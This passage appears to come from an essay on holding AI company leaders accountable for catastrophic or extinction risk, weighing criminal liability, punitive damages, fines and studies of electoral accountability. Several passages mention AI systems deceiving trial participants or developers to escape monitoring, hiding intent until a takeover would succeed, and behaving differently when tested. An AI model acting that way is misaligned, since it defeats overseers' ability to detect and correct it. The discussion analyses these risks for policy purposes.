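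The comparison with drunk driving is weaker for the AI risk that matters most, human extinction. Police can justify a blood alcohol limit with records of thousands of crashes, but there are no such records for human extinction. McKinnon relies on the philosopher Henry Shue, who thinks we may ignore exact probabilities if the possible loss is massive, prevention isn't too expensive, and we understand how the loss would happen and can see the conditions for it developing. Climate change fits this description fairly well. McKinnon places AI among the technological dangers for which there is far less evidence, and a defendant would certainly argue that nobody has shown how his system could kill everyone.

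Requiring proof of recklessness would also put executives who had acknowledged the danger at a disadvantage. In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They would find it difficult to tell a court that they had been unaware of the danger. An executive who had always sincerely dismissed it as science fiction would have a better defence, even if he took fewer precautions. A court could avoid this by asking what a reasonable developer would have known, but that would turn the offence into negligence, for which people are more reluctant to send anyone to prison.

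McKinnon herself raises two practical doubts. The new crime might make international criminal law even more fragile, and it might lead rich and powerful offenders to hide what they are doing, which could increase the danger. A third doubt is jurisdiction, because the United States and China, where most frontier developers work, don't belong to the International Criminal Court.

### Fines and criminal penalties in 2026

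AI laws already punish some conduct before any harm occurs, mostly failures to assess, document or report risks. Since August 2026, Article 101 of the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, allows fines of up to 1 million dollars per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows up to 1 million dollars for a first violation and 3 million for later ones.

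A developer with revenue of 50 billion dollars a year, a realistic figure for a leading company in 2026, would face a maximum fine of 1.5 billion dollars in Europe. It would take in the Californian maximum in about ten minutes and New York's in about half an hour. Several violations could multiply these sums, but it would take 1,500 separate violations in California to equal the European fine. Even that fine is smaller than the 2-billion-dollar gain from going ahead in the earlier example of deterrence, so a leader who thought only about money would accept it. These fines may still achieve something if the duties they enforce are easy to meet, since a company has little reason to break a law that only requires it to publish a report. But they are far too small to stop a company that badly wants to take a risk.

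Recent American bills don't change this much. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would fine a developer at least 1 million dollars a day for deploying an advanced system without taking part in a federal testing programme, but the company in the example earns about 137 million dollars a day. The same senators' GUARD Act, introduced a month later, would create criminal offences, but these concern chatbots that sexually exploit children or encourage them to harm themselves, and the maximum fine is 100,000 dollars. Neither bill would make it a crime for an executive to endanger the public at large. A bill introduced in Illinois in 2026 would shield developers from liability for some mass-casualty disasters if they had published safety reports and hadn't acted intentionally or recklessly.

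Criminal liability for executives has more precedent in finance. In 2013 Britain made it an offence for a senior banker to take a decision that causes a bank to fail, if the banker knew of the risk and their conduct fell far below what one could reasonably expect. The maximum sentence is seven years. A legislature could adapt this offence to AI, but the British version applies only once the bank has failed. For an irreversible disaster, the law would have to drop that requirement and punish the decision itself, as McKinnon proposes.

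### Disasters that give no warning

Weil's scheme has nothing to penalize if no near miss occurs. He replies that a developer that expects to pay after an accident will take care beforehand, so the accident doesn't have to happen and, in the best case, nobody ever pays. This argument is correct within limits. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a lawsuit is enough to make a developer take care if the damages are 1,000 times the expected loss and the developer can pay them.

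The reply fails when the most dangerous systems are also the least likely to have small accidents. As n approaches zero, the damages required for each accident grow without limit, but the company can pay only so much. A system clever enough to take control might behave perfectly until it was sure of success. Weil thinks some such systems would still act too early, for example because they expected their makers to retrain them if they waited, and a failed attempt would give the courts a case. But he doesn't claim to know how common this would be. Elsewhere he concedes that the scheme won't deter a large disaster unless smaller, more likely accidents tend to accompany it.

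This leaves the approach weakest against the outcome people most wanted it to address. It can also penalize two developers very differently for running exactly the same risk. The one whose system misbehaves early would pay 100 billion dollars, while the other would pay nothing and might go on to cause the catastrophe. Economists don't mind, because both faced the same expected penalty when they decided to take the risk. People who think punishment should fit what someone did may find this harder to accept.

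### Ratios, and the price of extinction

American courts would probably not award such damages under existing law. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court threw out an award of 145 million dollars in punitive damages to a couple who had received 1 million in compensation, and said that awards of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. If the participants in the clinical trial won 200 million dollars in compensation, extra damages of nine times that amount would be 1.8 billion, less than 2 per cent of the 100 billion that the formula requires.

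An older case, *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), supports Weil's view. The court upheld $10 million in punitive damages where the actual loss was $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm if it had succeeded. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court explained that only potential harm to the plaintiff counts. It said a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit, a group that would include nearly everyone an AI catastrophe might kill.

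Courts also normally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages. Weil would drop this requirement but admits that judges probably won't. Many people think that punitive damages express society's condemnation, so it seems wrong to impose them on a developer that wasn't even careless. He has more hope for legislatures. A statute could remove the requirement and would also warn companies in advance, which is part of what the constitutional limits are for. He also mentions that some of the money could go to someone other than the plaintiff. If it went to the state, it would look more like a fine and would face the separate constitutional ban on excessive fines. He concedes that American legislatures almost never make it easier to sue, but thinks that a rule making companies pay for their risks will look moderate once politicians are discussing bans.

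Critics also dispute the value assigned to the catastrophe. The example used 100 trillion dollars, which covers only 10 million lives at the regulators' figure of 10 million dollars each. Counting all eight billion people alive gives 80,000 trillion dollars, 800 times as much, and including future generations would raise it further. Weil notes that most American states don't compensate people for the loss of their own lives, only their relatives and estates for other losses, so a literal reading of current law would value a quick and painless extinction at zero.

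Much of this disagreement makes no difference to a developer without insurance. The company in the example can pay at most 50 billion dollars, and it reaches that limit when the jury values the catastrophe at 50 trillion, so any higher value has the same effect. With fees and compulsory insurance, the value can determine whether the project goes ahead. At 100 trillion, a 1 in 1,000,000 risk costs the developer 100 million dollars, which is affordable. If the value counts every living person, the same risk costs 80 billion, which amounts to a ban. A ban may be the right answer, since a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of killing everyone is equivalent, on average, to 8,000 deaths, and no country would license a product that it expected to kill 8,000 people for one company's profit. But whoever picks the value is then deciding whether to allow the project, and a jury in a single case is an odd body to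 make that decision.

Weil accepts that juries would be inaccurate, but thinks that is acceptable as long as they aren't biased in one direction. Random errors average out for a developer considering many possible verdicts. But a jury that sees an AI system misbehave in one frightening way may well be biased toward exaggerating how dangerous the system had looked beforehand.

### The reward for silence

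Large penalties for near misses give companies a strong reason to hide them. A developer that discovers a system deceiving trial participants could face 100 billion dollars in damages if it reports the deception, and might avoid them by saying nothing. California's SB 53 now requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Some incidents must be reported even if nobody was hurt, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. But a company that breaks this rule faces a fine of 1 million dollars. If reporting would make it liable for 100 billion, staying silent is cheaper on average unless discovery is very likely.

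The standard answer in economics is to increase damages to make up for undiscovered cases. If one near miss in four comes to light, the damages for each discovered one should be four times as high. This preserves deterrence when companies can't affect the chance of discovery, but they can, and a fourfold penalty gives them even more reason to hide near misses.

A better remedy is to separate the penalty for concealment from the penalty for the accident. A legislature could reduce damages for companies that report promptly, much as competition authorities waive the fine for the first cartel member to confess. It could also make hiding an incident a crime for which executives can be imprisoned. Concealment is easier to prove than recklessness about extinction because prosecutors can use emails, deleted files and employees' testimony. SB 53 already protects some employees who report catastrophic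 risks. These measures depend on people inside the company who know what happened and are willing to say so, and a developer that leaves more of its work to AI systems will have fewer of them.

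## The view that results matter more than later accountability

Weil and McKinnon look for ways to punish leaders while courts still exist. People who judge decisions by their results may object that if a leader makes the choice that saves the most lives, it hardly matters whether anybody could have punished her for a worse one.

People often treat several separate claims for this view as one, though it is possible to accept any one of them and reject the rest. One claim is that holding back also leads to deaths and may leave the decision to someone more reckless. Another is that leaders who would die with everyone else need no further threat to deter them. Critics of the AI industry add a different complaint, that talk of extinction distracts courts and regulators from harms they could deal with today.

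### People who die while others wait

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the most detailed case that waiting does harm. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, many of them from diseases and ageing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could find cures for much of what kills them. He therefore compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation and will certainly die without it. He rejects the common comparison of AI development to Russian roulette.

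His simplest calculation assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. Success would lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching the system kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. The limit depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If success added only 20 years, it would fall to 33 per cent. It also differs from person to person. With the same 20 extra years, someone who already has 60 years left should accept a risk of up to 25 per cent, and someone with five years left a risk of up to 80 per cent. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict, and says that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable.

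A developer can also launch later, when the system is safer. In Bostrom's basic model of timing, a person has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying in any year before the launch. Waiting another year is worthwhile, roughly, if safety work during that year cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than 2.5 per cent multiplied by the chance that a launch today would succeed. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and each year's work removes a tenth of what remains, the best wait is about nine years, which lowers the risk to about 19 per cent. If each year's work removes only a hundredth, the best choice in the model is to launch at once, even with a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone.

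Few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. Bostrom acknowledges this, and his later models allow for such caution. But the standard adjustment he takes from health economics would lower the limit in the simplest calculation only from 97 to about 93 per cent.

Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, and he warns in a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that it leaves out other important factors. For readers who want a practical lesson, he suggests moving quickly until such a system exists and then perhaps pausing briefly before deploying it, since researchers can learn much more from the real system than from its predecessors. The mathematical statistician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent.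 The argument has also reached people who may have to make the decision. Clark (2026) summarized it in *Import AI 445*, an issue of his newsletter.

### Who counts, and who agreed

Bostrom's 2026 paper considers only people who already exist. His earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), counts everyone who might exist in future and strongly favours safety over speed. It estimates that humanity loses more than ten trillion possible lives for every second it delays settling the surrounding galaxies. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay wastes only a tiny fraction of what they could support. If they remain usable for one billion years, a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of ever reaching them is worth 1 per cent of that time, or ten million years of delay.

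Someone who cares about future people should therefore accept almost any realistic delay that reduces the risk of extinction even slightly. A permanent ban is the exception, because it would lose the same future that extinction would. Bostrom worries in the 2026 paper that a temporary pause could become permanent.

Pausing is irreversible in a narrower sense than launching. Nobody can bring back the people who die during a pause, but the survivors can still end it, whereas they may be unable to undo a launch. This difference is what matters for the rule against irreversible majority decisions. The deaths don't remove it, but they are a serious reason to keep the pause short.

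The comparison with surgery also assumes that the patient has agreed to the operation and that the family can sue a careless surgeon. The leaders of an AI project would be operating on eight billion people, many of whom would refuse. By Bostrom's own figures, young and healthy people have better reasons to refuse than others. His calculation might show that the gamble is good for people on average, but the leaders of a particular company would need a separate argument to show that they have the authority to take it on everyone's behalf.

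### What waiting can teach

People who care only about results have their own reason to delay an irreversible step. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set it out in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A government deciding whether to flood a valley for a dam may not yet know how much people will come to value the valley. If it floods the valley now, it can't act on what it learns later. If it waits, it can still build the dam or decide against it. This freedom to act on later information has a value, which economists call option value, and even a government that doesn't mind risk should take it into account.

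Suppose that launching an AI system now would be worth +100 with a probability of 0.95 and −1,000 with a probability of 0.05. On average it is worth

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45

which is better than never launching it, if that is worth zero. Now let the developer wait until tests reveal which case holds. The delay reduces the gain from 100 to 80, since people go without the benefits in the meantime, but the developer never launches a dangerous system. Waiting is then worth

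0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 0 = 76

so it is much the better choice, even though it sacrifices a fifth of the gain. If the developer learns nothing and launches anyway, waiting is worth only 26, because the danger is the same and the gain is smaller.

Real tests fall between these extremes. If they detect a dangerous system with probability q and never flag a safe one, waiting is worth 26 + 50q, which exceeds 45 once q is above 0.38. Even fairly poor tests can therefore justify the delay. Bostrom finds something similar when he adds tests to his own model. His tests can identify a terrible system, though they can't reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent risk. They still improve the average result, because the developer launches sooner when a system keeps passing and later when it keeps failing.

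Bostrom adds that testing is valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. In the example, q is therefore the chance that the tests detect the danger and the leaders then stop. If the tests catch 60 per cent of dangerous systems and the leaders heed 60 per cent of the warnings, q is 0.36, and the developer would do better to launch at once. A regulator that could order a halt after a failed test might raise q to 0.6, which would make waiting worth 56. So even someone who cares only about results has a reason to want a forum with real power in place before the launch.

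### A more reckless rival

Waiting looks worse if somebody else may act in the meantime. Among the many ways a pause could backfire, Bostrom mentions that the work might shift to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative states. Let a rival's system carry a 15 per cent risk of the same disaster and promise the same gain. If the rival launches it, the average result is 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 1,000, or −65. If r is the chance that this happens during the delay, waiting is better than launching now only while

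76 × (1 − r) − 65 × r > 45

which means while r is below about 0.22. A careful developer who thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the rival will launch first would get a better average result by going ahead immediately, whether or not a forum had approved.

This is a powerful argument if its assumptions are true, but the leaders who would use it are badly placed to judge them. They have to believe that their own system is safer than the rival's. If it carries the same 15 per cent risk, launching it is worth −65, the same as letting the rival launch, so they gain nothing by going first. They also have to believe that their launch would stop the rival, because if the rival goes ahead regardless, the world faces both risks.

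r also depends on what each side expects of the other. If two developers each put their own risk at 5 per cent and the other's at 15, each will launch as soon as it thinks the other has more than a 22 per cent chance of launching, and each one's preparations make the other more worried. If they could check that both had stopped, r would fall and both would prefer to wait. Bostrom considers an arrangement of this kind, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a limited time while inspectors verify that their biggest AI data centres are idle. Without any agreement, a leading developer can pause only until its competitors catch up, and he thinks current leads are a few months. The danger from a rival is therefore at least as good a reason to build a forum that both sides answer to as to launch first.

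### Leaders who would die too

Passengers trust pilots partly because the pilot would die in the same crash. Some people think the leaders of an AI project similarly need no other sanction, because they too would be victims of a disaster it caused.

Shared fate would work well if leaders wanted what everyone else wants, since any risk worth taking for themselves would then be worth taking for the public. But how much risk would an ordinary person accept for the sake of what AI might bring? The Stanford economist Charles Jones has built a model of this choice. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of ending human life. Let g be the growth rate, δ the annual risk and v the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Using the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

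δ × v < g

A year of life in the United States is worth about 250,000 dollars by the usual estimates, and average consumption is about 40,000 dollars, so v, the ratio of the two, is about 6. If the annual risk is 1 per cent, the left side is 6 per cent, which is below 10 per cent, so people should go ahead. As they get richer they have more to lose, so v rises, and they should stop when v reaches 10. If the annual risk is 2 per cent, the left side starts at 12 per cent, so they should never begin.

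How long it takes v to reach 10 depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money declines, which economists express as a coefficient of risk aversion. If the coefficient is 1, every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount. People should then use the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the coefficient is 2, there is a limit to how good life can get, and each doubling of consumption closes only half the remaining gap. People should then stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of about 4 per cent.

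In a second version of the model, the whole risk comes at the moment people adopt the AI, and the AI may also halve the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100. Jones calculates the highest risk of extinction worth accepting:

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption, same death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
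| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

In the two lower rows, a longer life justifies a great deal of risk, but even unlimited wealth justifies little. Jones explains that extra years are "in the same units" as the danger, because people are trading one chance of dying for another. Giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk if AI only makes people richer, but can raise it above 90 per cent if AI also halves the death rate, because later generations would live longer too.

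Jones says he made up the annual risks of 1 and 2 per cent as illustrations, and that his paper doesn't settle whether to shut AI down. The paper also leaves out safety work, which might make waiting better. He cites research by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that delay can be best when some of a technology's harms are irreversible.

A leader who fears death as much as anyone could reasonably accept a 2 per cent or a 50 per cent risk of dying, depending on her attitude to money and how much longer she expects to live if the project succeeds. Facing the same danger as the public therefore won't make her share its attitudes. This is also a problem for anyone who wants to judge the decision by its results, because somebody has to decide how cautious to be on behalf of everyone exposed before anyone can say which choice has the best results. Economists have no special authority to make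 that decision.

### What leaders gain that others do not

Jones points out that people who are already rich should be less willing to gamble, because more money would add little to their lives. In the model, someone with a risk aversion of 2 who consumes ten times the American average should refuse even unlimited wealth if the risk of death is above about 0.7 per cent. Leaders of large AI companies can consume far more than that, so if they think like the people in the model, they won't take large risks for profit alone.

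Personal rewards might lead the people building an AI system to accept more risk than the public would. Bostrom notes that people who take part in a successful launch could gain "disproportionate profits and glory". A leader with a risk aversion of 2 might differ from the average person only in that the fame of having built the system would be worth a tenth as much to her as everything else success would bring. If success would bring faster growth but not longer lives, the public should accept a risk of up to 4.9 per cent, while she should accept up to about 13.5 per cent. At any risk between those figures, she would go ahead even though the people exposed would refuse.

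Fame also goes mostly to whoever is first. If a leader waits and a rival launches a safe system six months after she could have, the public loses six months of benefits, but she loses nearly all the fame. She therefore has a much stronger reason to hurry than other people do.

Even a leader who doesn't care about fame may take too much risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) concludes that selfish people who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity should. One reason is that they will die fairly soon anyway, so someone with a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year loses a lot by waiting to deploy AGI. Humanity's annual chance of dying out from other causes is much smaller. If it is 0.1 per cent, someone who cares about the species' survival should usually keep waiting until another year of safety work would reduce the risk by less than about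 0.1 percentage points. Binder warns that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk when selfish people are willing to gamble this much.

The argument that leaders will be careful because they share the risk also does not account for the special badness of extinction. In Jones's model, a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. He acknowledges that many people see a large difference between the two, but a leader restrained only by fear for her own life has no reason to treat them differently.

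Shared fate is no safeguard if the leaders hope to use AI to seize power. If a project has a 5 per cent chance of ending free government, and its own leaders would end up in charge in four out of five such cases, they face at most a 1 per cent chance of dying as a result. They may count the other 4 per cent as a benefit. Even airlines, whose pilots gain nothing from a crash, don't rely on fear of death alone. Regulators license pilots and require flight recorders, and investigators examine each serious accident.

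### Harms that a court could deal with today

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, objects to how much attention extinction receives. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say in the organization's position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, that they take long-term risks seriously but think these have come to overshadow present ones.

Some argue that extinction is a convenient risk for AI companies to discuss. If AI remains controllable, the companies keep their profits, and if it doesn't, profits no longer matter. Companies can therefore fund safety research and look responsible while avoiding accountability for more immediate harms, such as chatbots that manipulate their users' emotions.

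Loi and colleagues also reject the kind of arithmetic that Bostrom used in 2003. When even a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe is multiplied by countless future generations, the result outweighs any violation of a living person's rights. The probabilities are often surveyed experts' opinions rather than measured frequencies. The method may also neglect dangers with complicated causes. For example, human rights violations could weaken democracies, which might then be unable to cooperate against an existential threat. The position paper calls this path to collapse about as plausible as AI misalignment, but admits that its claim about neglected risks needs empirical research.

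These warnings about invented numbers are fair, and they apply to the 0.05 and the −1,000 in the example of waiting. But a company's interest in talking about a danger is weak evidence about whether the danger is real. Companies can also talk about the danger without consequence only while doing so brings no legal duties. Weil's damages or McKinnon's crime would impose heavy penalties on a developer for risking extinction, long before the worst happened. The complaint also doesn't help a leader who wants to escape accountability, since AlgorithmWatch is asking for more accountability.

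The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also want policymakers to worry less about superintelligence, but for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they predict that AI will change society gradually, as earlier technologies did. They argue that if this is right, drastic measures to control superintelligence would make matters much worse, and they prefer policies that reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, points out that their argument doesn't extend to laws against current harms such as deepfakes. The argument is therefore mainly an objection to certain remedies, and it doesn't support leaving developers alone.

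The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, disagrees with the prediction. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also denies that policymakers can set some risks aside as speculative. This reply is stronger where accountability is concerned, because courts usually act after a harm has become concrete, which would be too late for a decision that could remove the courts.

### Duties that serve both purposes

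Despite this disagreement, the two groups want some of the same laws. Their joint article from November 2025, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025), supports independent audits and transparency requirements for developers, and calls for governments to prevent recursive self-improvement that no outsider is monitoring. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* (2026), a draft American bill, the Great American AI Act, would adopt transparency rules similar to those in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and would add third-party audits by "independent verification organizations".

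An auditor who is allowed to read a developer's test records and question its staff could use one inspection to check whether a recruitment system rejects qualified women and whether a new model behaves differently when it appears to detect that researchers are testing it. A law that protects employees who report problems would help in both cases.

Loi and colleagues accept that work on present and future risks could in theory support each other, but they think this fails in practice as long as one side gives extinction overwhelming weight. That is a problem when a charity divides its money or an auditor chooses what to examine first. It is less of a problem for a legal duty, because two legislators can vote for the same audit even if one fears discrimination and the other fears extinction. The law can also require auditors to examine both risks, so that neither is neglected because of an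 auditor's own priorities.

The overlap is incomplete, though, because most present harms occur after a company has released a system to customers, while the most dangerous decision may involve a model that only the company is using. A duty that begins at release would not cover that decision. Audits for discrimination would still be useful preparation, because regulatory staff who have forced a company to hand over test records know what to ask for next time.

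## Whether the prospect of punishment changes what leaders do

The harm from losing a forum depends partly on whether it was changing anyone's behaviour. If leaders act much the same when nobody can punish them later, an accountability gap does less harm than it seems to, at least for people who judge decisions by their results.

Nobody can test whether the prospect of punishment changes how leaders decide whether to let AI systems design their successors. The closest natural experiment is term limits, which remove the threat of being voted out for some politicians but not for others in the same job.

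### Governors who cannot run again

Many American states stop governors from serving more than one or two terms in a row. A governor in her last permitted term can't lose the next election, so comparing her with governors who can run again gives a rough measure of what the threat of dismissal achieves. Besley and Case made this comparison for 1950 to 1986 in *Does Electoral Accountability Affect Economic Policy Choices?* (1995). They found that the term limit affected taxes, spending and other policies when a Democrat was in office. Taxes and spending per person were higher under governors who couldn't run again, and state income fell.

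When Besley and Case added data up to the mid-1990s, they found that the effect of term limits had gradually disappeared, and they suspected that they had left out a variable. Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011), in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*, think it was the number of terms allowed. In the 1950s, most governors under a term limit could serve only one term. Many states later allowed two, so more of the governors who couldn't run again were people whom voters had already reelected. They were better at the job on average, which hid the effect of no longer facing the threat of being voted out.

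To separate the two effects, Alt and colleagues used data from 1950 to 2000 on 14 states that moved from a one-term to a two-term limit. They compared first-term governors who could run again with first-term governors who couldn't. Both groups had won one election, so the difference should come from incentives. They also compared first-term and second-term governors who couldn't run again. Neither group had an election ahead, so that difference should come from selection and experience. They controlled for each state's income, population, party control and long-term trends.

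| Compared with first-term governors who could not run again | First-term governors who could run again (incentives) | Second-term governors who could not (selection and experience) |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per person | about 5% lower | about 4% lower |
| Taxes per person | about 4% lower | about 3% lower |
| State borrowing costs | 0.06 points lower | 0.07 points lower |
| Annual growth | 0.7 points higher | 0.5 points higher, but statistically uncertain |

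In these states, the threat of dismissal had about as large an effect as selection and experience combined. Alt and colleagues warn against treating this as a general rule. Their results were weaker when they compared states that had always had a two-term limit with states that had none. Governors who couldn't run again still had clearly higher borrowing costs, but the differences in spending and growth were too small to distinguish from chance.

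Low taxes and spending count as good performance in this research because voters tend to punish governors for raising them, though someone who wanted better schools might disagree. The studies measure how far elections push politicians towards what voters reward. This influence seems to extend beyond budgets. List and Sturm (2006) found strong effects of electoral incentives on governors' environmental policy, which many people had thought too minor an issue for elections to influence. Alt and colleagues cite research showing that American judges who face competitive partisan elections pass harsher sentences, mostly because of the electoral incentive, though this doesn't mean that they are better judges.

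Evidence from the US Congress is more mixed. According to the studies that Alt and colleagues review, members about to retire vote less often. Some researchers found no significant change in how they vote, while others found that they follow their own views more.

A weaker incentive can even help voters. Smart and Sturm argue in *Term Limits and Electoral Accountability* that politicians with less to gain from another term are more willing to act on their real preferences, so voters learn those preferences sooner and can remove the people they disagree with. This supports the selection view, but only for offices in which voters see a first term before anything irreversible happens.

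### Brazilian mayors and the auditors

Audits in Brazil provide a more direct measure of misconduct. From 2003 the federal government chose towns by lottery and sent 10 to 15 auditors to each for about a week to check how the mayor had spent federal funds. *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2011) used the reports on 476 towns. Mayors could serve at most two terms in a row, so some could seek re-election and others could not.

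Corruption affected 7.4 per cent of the audited money under second-term mayors and 5.5 per cent under first-term mayors. Ferraz and Finan estimate that corruption was 27 per cent lower under first-term mayors, and that the average second-term mayor stole about 55,000 dollars more. The gap remained when they compared second-term mayors only with first-term mayors who had held the office before, or only with those who later won re-election, so skill and experience probably don't explain it.

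Ferraz and Finan also compared towns where the previous mayor had narrowly won or narrowly lost in 2000, which should remove most differences between the towns themselves. The estimated gap in corruption ranged from 2.8 to 4.7 percentage points, but the most flexible version was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Their 2007 draft, *Electoral Accountability and Corruption in Local Governments*, found that mayors in their final term misappropriated a 57 per cent larger share, while the published averages imply about 35 per cent. It therefore seems fairly safe to believe that the prospect of re-election reduced corruption, but less safe to rely on any particular figure.

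The prospect of re-election had no detectable effect on less visible failings, such as storing medicine badly or awarding a contract after too few companies had bid. In the 366 towns where Ferraz and Finan measured these, first-term mayors did no better than second-term mayors. This is discouraging for AI, because voters can't punish failings they don't notice, and an inadequate safety test inside a company, like badly stored medicine, is harder to notice than an unbuilt road.

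The prospect of re-election also made little difference in towns with local media or a public prosecutor, but it cut corruption by 9 percentage points in towns without local media. This is slightly puzzling, since voters without local news should be less able to punish a corrupt mayor. *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2006) found that the audits reduced incumbents' chances of re-election by about 20 per cent, and by more in towns with radio stations. A plausible explanation is that fear of exposure or prosecution restrains mayors even when they no longer need votes.

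If so, a society can lose one forum without much harm as long as others still work. That is reassuring about last-term presidents, but an accountability gap removes every forum at once. The term-limit studies probably understate the harm from such a gap, because the politicians in them could still go to prison.

### Voters who reward the rescue

The threat of dismissal helps prevent catastrophe only if voters punish leaders for neglecting precautions. Healy and Malhotra tested this in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), using federal spending, disaster damage and presidential election results for more than 3,000 American counties between 1988 and 2004. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on disaster relief, but not where it had spent more on preparedness, such as flood control. When Healy and Malhotra left out one election at a time, the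 estimated effect of preparedness spending on the vote was usually slightly negative and never distinguishable from zero.

Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar spent on disaster preparedness prevents about 15 dollars of damage, more than 7 within a single election cycle, so even quite impatient voters should want it. Yet the federal government spent an average of 3.05 billion dollars a year on relief and only 195 million on preparedness. Federal emergency officials told them that their agency had moved towards relief partly because critics of its work after an earthquake in 1989 and a hurricane in 1992 had focused on its failures to help the victims. The prospect of blame did change what officials did, but it led them to focus on helping quickly after a disaster.

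Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that voters do care about prevention. In their survey of 2,932 Americans, 69 per cent would put prevention before relief and 20 per cent would put relief first. A second survey, of 2,104 people two years later, also found strong support for prevention. Respondents favoured hypothetical governors who had spent more on it. Real ballot measures to fund prevention passed as often as other measures.

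The two studies can be reconciled, because a survey that describes a governor's record on prevention gives respondents information that voters usually lack. Gilens and colleagues suggest that people hear about relief because it follows a newsworthy disaster, but rarely hear about a flood wall that held. They also cite evidence that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief.

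Living through a disaster may not be enough to correct this. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes research that traced opposition to preparedness spending to missing or mistaken information rather than inexperience with disasters. Voters might likewise learn little about precautions from a near miss with an AI system unless someone explains what would have prevented it.

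The problem is worse for rare dangers. A precaution that halves the annual chance of a catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent lowers the chance over a four-year term from about 4 per cent to about 2 per cent. In 98 terms out of 100, the precaution makes no difference that voters could see, although they pay for it every time. No relief effort could follow human extinction, so disaster policy could help only through precautions, which voters rarely reward.

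### Blaming people for bad luck

When something does happen, people tend to judge the decision by its result. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed this in five experiments with undergraduates, reported in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70. The operation killed 8 per cent of patients, and his doctor decided to go ahead. Students thought better of the decision if they read that the man had survived than if he had died, even though they knew everything the doctor had known.

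Baron and Hershey found the same pattern when they asked students how competent a decision-maker was, or whether they would let that person decide for them. It also appeared in decisions about money. Students who were asked whether outcomes ought to count said no, but still let outcomes affect their judgments. The first experiment had only 20 participants, but Aiyer and colleagues repeated it in 2023 with nearly 700 people and found the bias again.

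Voters seem to do something similar. Healy and Malhotra cite research by Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels, who found that voters punish the party in power after droughts and floods.

It is often sensible to learn from results. Patients rarely know the true odds of an operation, so they have good reason to suspect a surgeon's judgement if her patients keep dying. The students in the experiments did not have this reason, because they already knew the odds. Even when learning from results is sensible, it fails if the worst result leaves nobody to learn from it.

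### Gambles that only survivors can judge

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President John F. Kennedy thought the chance of war was "somewhere between one out of three and even", according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen. The crisis ended without war, and Kennedy's approval rating rose by more than ten points. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had to withdraw his missiles from Cuba, and his colleagues held the episode against him when they removed him two years later. Each man faced a forum that could reward or punish him for how he handled the crisis, but neither forum might have survived a nuclear war to judge him for it.

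Anyone who judges a gamble of this kind has seen it either succeed or fail mildly, which is why Gross's official could be so sure of a grateful public. If people also judge by results, they can even favour the more dangerous choice.

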